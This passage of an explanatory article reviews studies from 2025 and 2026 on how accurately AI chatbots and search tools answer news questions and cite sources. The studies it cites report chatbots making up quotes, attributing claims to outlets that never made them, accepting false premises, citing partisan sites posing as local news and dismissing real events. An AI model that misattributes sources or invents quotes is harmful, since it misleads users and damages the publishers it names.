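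To find out whether licensing deals help on average, researchers would need to compare many publishers that have deals with many similar ones that don't. The number of publishers would matter more than the number of articles. After the first study, its researchers wrote that measuring the true frequency of errors would take "more rigorous experimentation".

### Should users know better?

Mark Howard of Time offered a different defence, saying "shame on them" of users who expect perfect accuracy, which implies that sensible users already know to be careful. He didn't dismiss the errors, but he thought the tools would keep improving and told the researchers that "today is the worst that the product will ever be".

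Two interview studies suggest that users know, up to a point, that AI answers can be wrong. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, and his colleagues interviewed twenty people, who knew the answers weren't perfect but thought the convenience was worth it. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), covers habitual chatbot users in the United States and India. Well over half of the interviewees had received inaccurate information at least once, and it hadn't put them off.

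Citations can lead people to trust an AI answer without checking it. Hagar's participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), some called this a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust what the AI told them. Most interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* likewise assumed that an answer accurately reflected the sources it listed, and one reasoned that they didn't need to double-check because they were able to.

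Even a fairly careful user may therefore miss a wrong citation, because they rely on the outlet's name to judge the answer. CNTI's interviewees mainly checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already believed. One noticed that a chatbot had supplied last year's football schedule, but only because they already followed the sport. Someone asking where an unfamiliar quote came from has no such knowledge. When interviewees did check, the most common method was to ask a second chatbot, which could easily be wrong too.

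CNTI interviewed 53 people and Northwestern interviewed 20, too few to show how common these habits are, but survey results are consistent with the interviews. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what was true. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in Britain say they click through to links. That figure comes from an Ipsos study for a publishers' association, which has an interest in showing that AI takes readers away.

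Howard's point is fair insofar as nobody should expect perfection. But it is a harder point for an AI company to make, because these companies offer links for checking answers while selling the convenience of not having to check. Perplexity told the court that its users are free to click through to the sources. According to MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026), the Times and the Tribune replied in May 2026 that Perplexity had expressly encouraged users to "skip the links".

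## What other tests of AI and news show: the BBC, the European Broadcasting Union and studies from 2026

OpenAI called the Tow Center's test atypical, but other researchers have asked AI search tools more ordinary questions, such as who the Pope is or why the United States bombed Yemen. The Tow Center's tests also can't settle whether newer tools have fixed the problem or whether people would be better off with an ordinary search engine, and these other studies offer evidence on both.

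### Sourcing errors on everyday questions

The BBC published the first of these studies in February 2025, a month before the Tow Center's second test. Its journalists reviewed 362 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news and found a significant issue in 51% of them.

The BBC then ran a larger version with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the same four tools in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers chose those that the most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. The broadcasters collected answers from the free versions of the tools in late May and early June 2025.

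Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which tool had written them. They used five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions that weren't in the source, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. The worst rating on each was "significant issue", for faults such as an inaccuracy that could materially mislead a reader.

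The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure would be about 18%.

Sourcing does fail on ordinary questions, though in different ways than in the Tow Center's tests. When a Swiss broadcaster asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many numbers that appeared in neither of its two sources. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported the criticism. Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham bin collectors included two quotes that the BBC couldn't find anywhere and a third with altered wording. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes,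 12% had significant problems with the quotes.

Some answers were also out of date. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Seven months later, ChatGPT's answer about Maduro's capture was similarly dismissive.

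The BBC also surveyed the public, which the Tow Center had not done, and 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People don't always behave as they predict, but the result supports the argument that a chatbot's errors hurt the publishers it names.

### Why 45% and 60% can't be ranked

It's tempting to set the broadcasters' 45% against the Tow Center's 60% and conclude that AI search does better on ordinary questions. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

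| | Tow Center, March 2025 | EBU and BBC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify the article an excerpt came from | Answer a question about the news |
| What counts as a failure | Article, publisher or URL wrong | A significant issue on any of five criteria |
| Judges | Researchers checking against a known article | 271 journalists using their judgement |
| Sample | 1,600 queries to eight tools | 2,709 answers from four tools |
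| Publishers' blocks on crawlers | In place | Lifted during the test |

A single dead link made an answer wrong in the Tow Center's study, but the broadcasters' 45% left out answers that had only minor faults, even several. Including those answers would have raised the figure to 81%.

Longer answers also have more places to go wrong. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. This is a share of claims, so it can't be compared directly with the 45% figure, which is a share of answers. If an answer made ten claims and each independently had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about 69% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

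The mix of tools differs too. The Tow Center's total includes Grok 3, its worst performer, and the broadcasters didn't test Grok at all.

How often an AI tool declines to answer can depend heavily on the task. Copilot declined more than half of the Tow Center's queries, but all four tools together declined only 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. Microsoft may have changed Copilot between February and May 2025, but it seems more likely that something about the Tow Center's excerpts made it decline.

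### Weak points in the broadcasters' study

Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The broadcasters added this to see how the tools treated their reporting, but it may have caused some of the errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases like "according to Radio France" while linking to a different source or to none. No other tool did so in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction in its wording but not in its choice of sources.

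Gemini's 72% may therefore be too high as an estimate for ordinary use, which would make the overall 31% too high as well. It is less clear that the instruction explains why 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page.

The judges also had a stake in the result, because they worked for the organisations whose reporting the tools were using, and those organisations want more control over their content and more attention from regulators. They may also have applied a stricter standard than most readers would. One BBC journalist objected to a ChatGPT answer in which police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. They had reopened it during his appeal. The journalist thought the error would bring an editorial complaint, but many readers wouldn't notice it.

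The organisers tried to limit bias by hiding the tools' names, giving the journalists worked examples and having project teams recheck every significant issue. Even so, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between languages, since the tools were more likely to include links when answering in English, but some is probably because some journalists judged more strictly than others. The study does not report how often two journalists would have rated the same answer alike.

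The report contains no replies from the four companies. OpenAI's earlier objection would be harder to make against this report because the questions came from real searches, although the added instruction still gives it some basis.

### Have the tools improved?

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, the only broadcaster that took part in both rounds. Its journalists found a significant issue in 51% of answers in the first round and 37% in the second. With 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, the 14-point fall has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Chance could explain the smaller fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%.

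The two rounds aren't fully comparable because the BBC used paid or enterprise versions of three tools in the first and only free versions in the second. It also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so they covered fewer fast-moving stories, which AI tools handle worst. Gemini's sourcing barely changed, with significant issues in 47% of its answers to the BBC, while the other three tools' rates fell to between 10% and 15%.

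NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that leading chatbots got worse over a similar period. They repeated false claims in response to 18% of its news prompts in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard concluded that this loss of caution had a real downside, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

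Fewer refusals probably explain only part of the increase. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated a false claim in 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered the remaining prompts equally badly, the rate would have risen to 26% rather than the 35% observed. The rest of the increase must be because they had been declining the harder prompts or because their answers got worse.

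By early 2026 the best models did very well on straightforward questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, tested six models with web search over two weeks in February. Each day the researchers used an AI model to write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, 2,100 questions in all. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

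Multiple choice makes the task easier, because a model can recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. When the researchers ran one day's questions in both formats, accuracy was 87% with options and about 71% without them. With web search turned off, models still got 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The Stanford-led team also looked at why models failed, which the Tow Center couldn't do. Retrieval problems accounted for 71.5% of the 1,497 errors. Sometimes the model found nothing useful, and sometimes it found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language pages that said 10–12%. The split is approximate, because three language models categorized the errors and all three agreed on only 54.5%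 of them. Still, the split suggests that many wrong answers come from real pages rather than invention.

Better answers didn't necessarily bring publishers more credit. All the questions came from BBC articles, but GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its responses, Claude never cited it, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, so a low rate may mean a company is respecting those restrictions. A user can then get the right answer from another outlet's version of the story without seeing the BBC's name, much as the Tow Center found with syndicated copies.

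The models did much worse when a question contained a subtle mistake. One altered question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, when the BBC had described the nine victims. The researchers gave four models 100 such questions each, with "insufficient information" among the six options. All four had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions, but on these Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

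The researchers warn that these questions, all in English and designed to mislead, don't measure everyday performance. They do test whether a tool can avoid giving a straight answer when it shouldn't, which was a concern of the Tow Center's. Tools that were highly accurate on other questions did not reliably do well on these.

Another study from 2026 found much worse results. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Only about 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures involved something else. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's own experts, explains that citing a foreign state-controlled outlet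 was enough to fail an answer. The Stanford-led team's scoring ignored both bias and choice of source, which is how it could rate over 90% of answers right in the same year that Forum AI failed 90% of answers about elections.

The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) used Forum AI's study to argue that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved". Forum AI's study can't show that, because it didn't ask chatbots to identify excerpts. All the companies in the Stanford-led study have since released newer models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Tow Center's task on newer tools, so it is unknown how well current products would identify excerpts.

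### Is ordinary search safer?

The Tow Center used Google as its benchmark, but search engines can also mislead people. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots and search engines directly. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

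*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and the search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches (15%). AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the ordinary links, mainly because of Bing. Google's summaries mostly got the stories right.

The chatbots' eight-point lead is uncertain. Its margin of error is about seven points, and that doesn't account for all the questions coming from only 15 stories. Including Russia's Yandex may also have lowered the search engines' average.

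The results also depend on how failure was defined. A search engine passed if at least one relevant result on the first page didn't repeat the falsehood, though the user would still have had to pick that result. The chatbots fully debunked the stories only about three-quarters of the time. Many of their other answers were what NPR called muddled, such as those that accepted a false story and added a caveat further down.

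One muddled answer contained the kind of misattribution the Tow Center studied. Meta AI credited a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published the claim, which came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Google said its products had done well but disputed the method. It argued that many "failed" responses still offered useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare". DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its AI answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, and Google has updated some of its responses, so repeating the same questions would partly measure those fixes.

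The chatbots handled false premises far better here than in the Stanford-led study. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the question. One likely reason is that NewsGuard had already fact-checked these known propaganda stories, while no fact-check exists for a small error in a user's question about yesterday's news. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, AI models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others.

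Reliable pages can also be scarce for local elections. In September 2026 NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on their handling of "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites posing as local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from Politico Magazine. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 answers, and pointed out that the site was partisan in only one. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%.

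Those rates don't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard based its queries on stories the partisan sites had covered. Each chatbot answered only 24 questions, so the ranking is rough. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells reliability labels for news sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes.

The audit shows a gap in the Tow Center's approach. If a chatbot took a claim from a pink slime site and linked to that site, the Tow Center would have scored the citation as correct. Readers who judge an answer by the names of its sources could still mistake the site for an ordinary local paper.

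A later NPR investigation offers a partial comparison with a search engine, which NewsGuard's test of election questions lacked. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House, 19 responses, about half the total, cited a network of fake local news sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. A lack of good local coverage therefore can't fully explain ChatGPT's citations, because Google had the same web to work with. But Google's AI isn't reliably better at avoiding such sites, since Gemini cited pink slime sites in 41.7% of its answers to NewsGuard.
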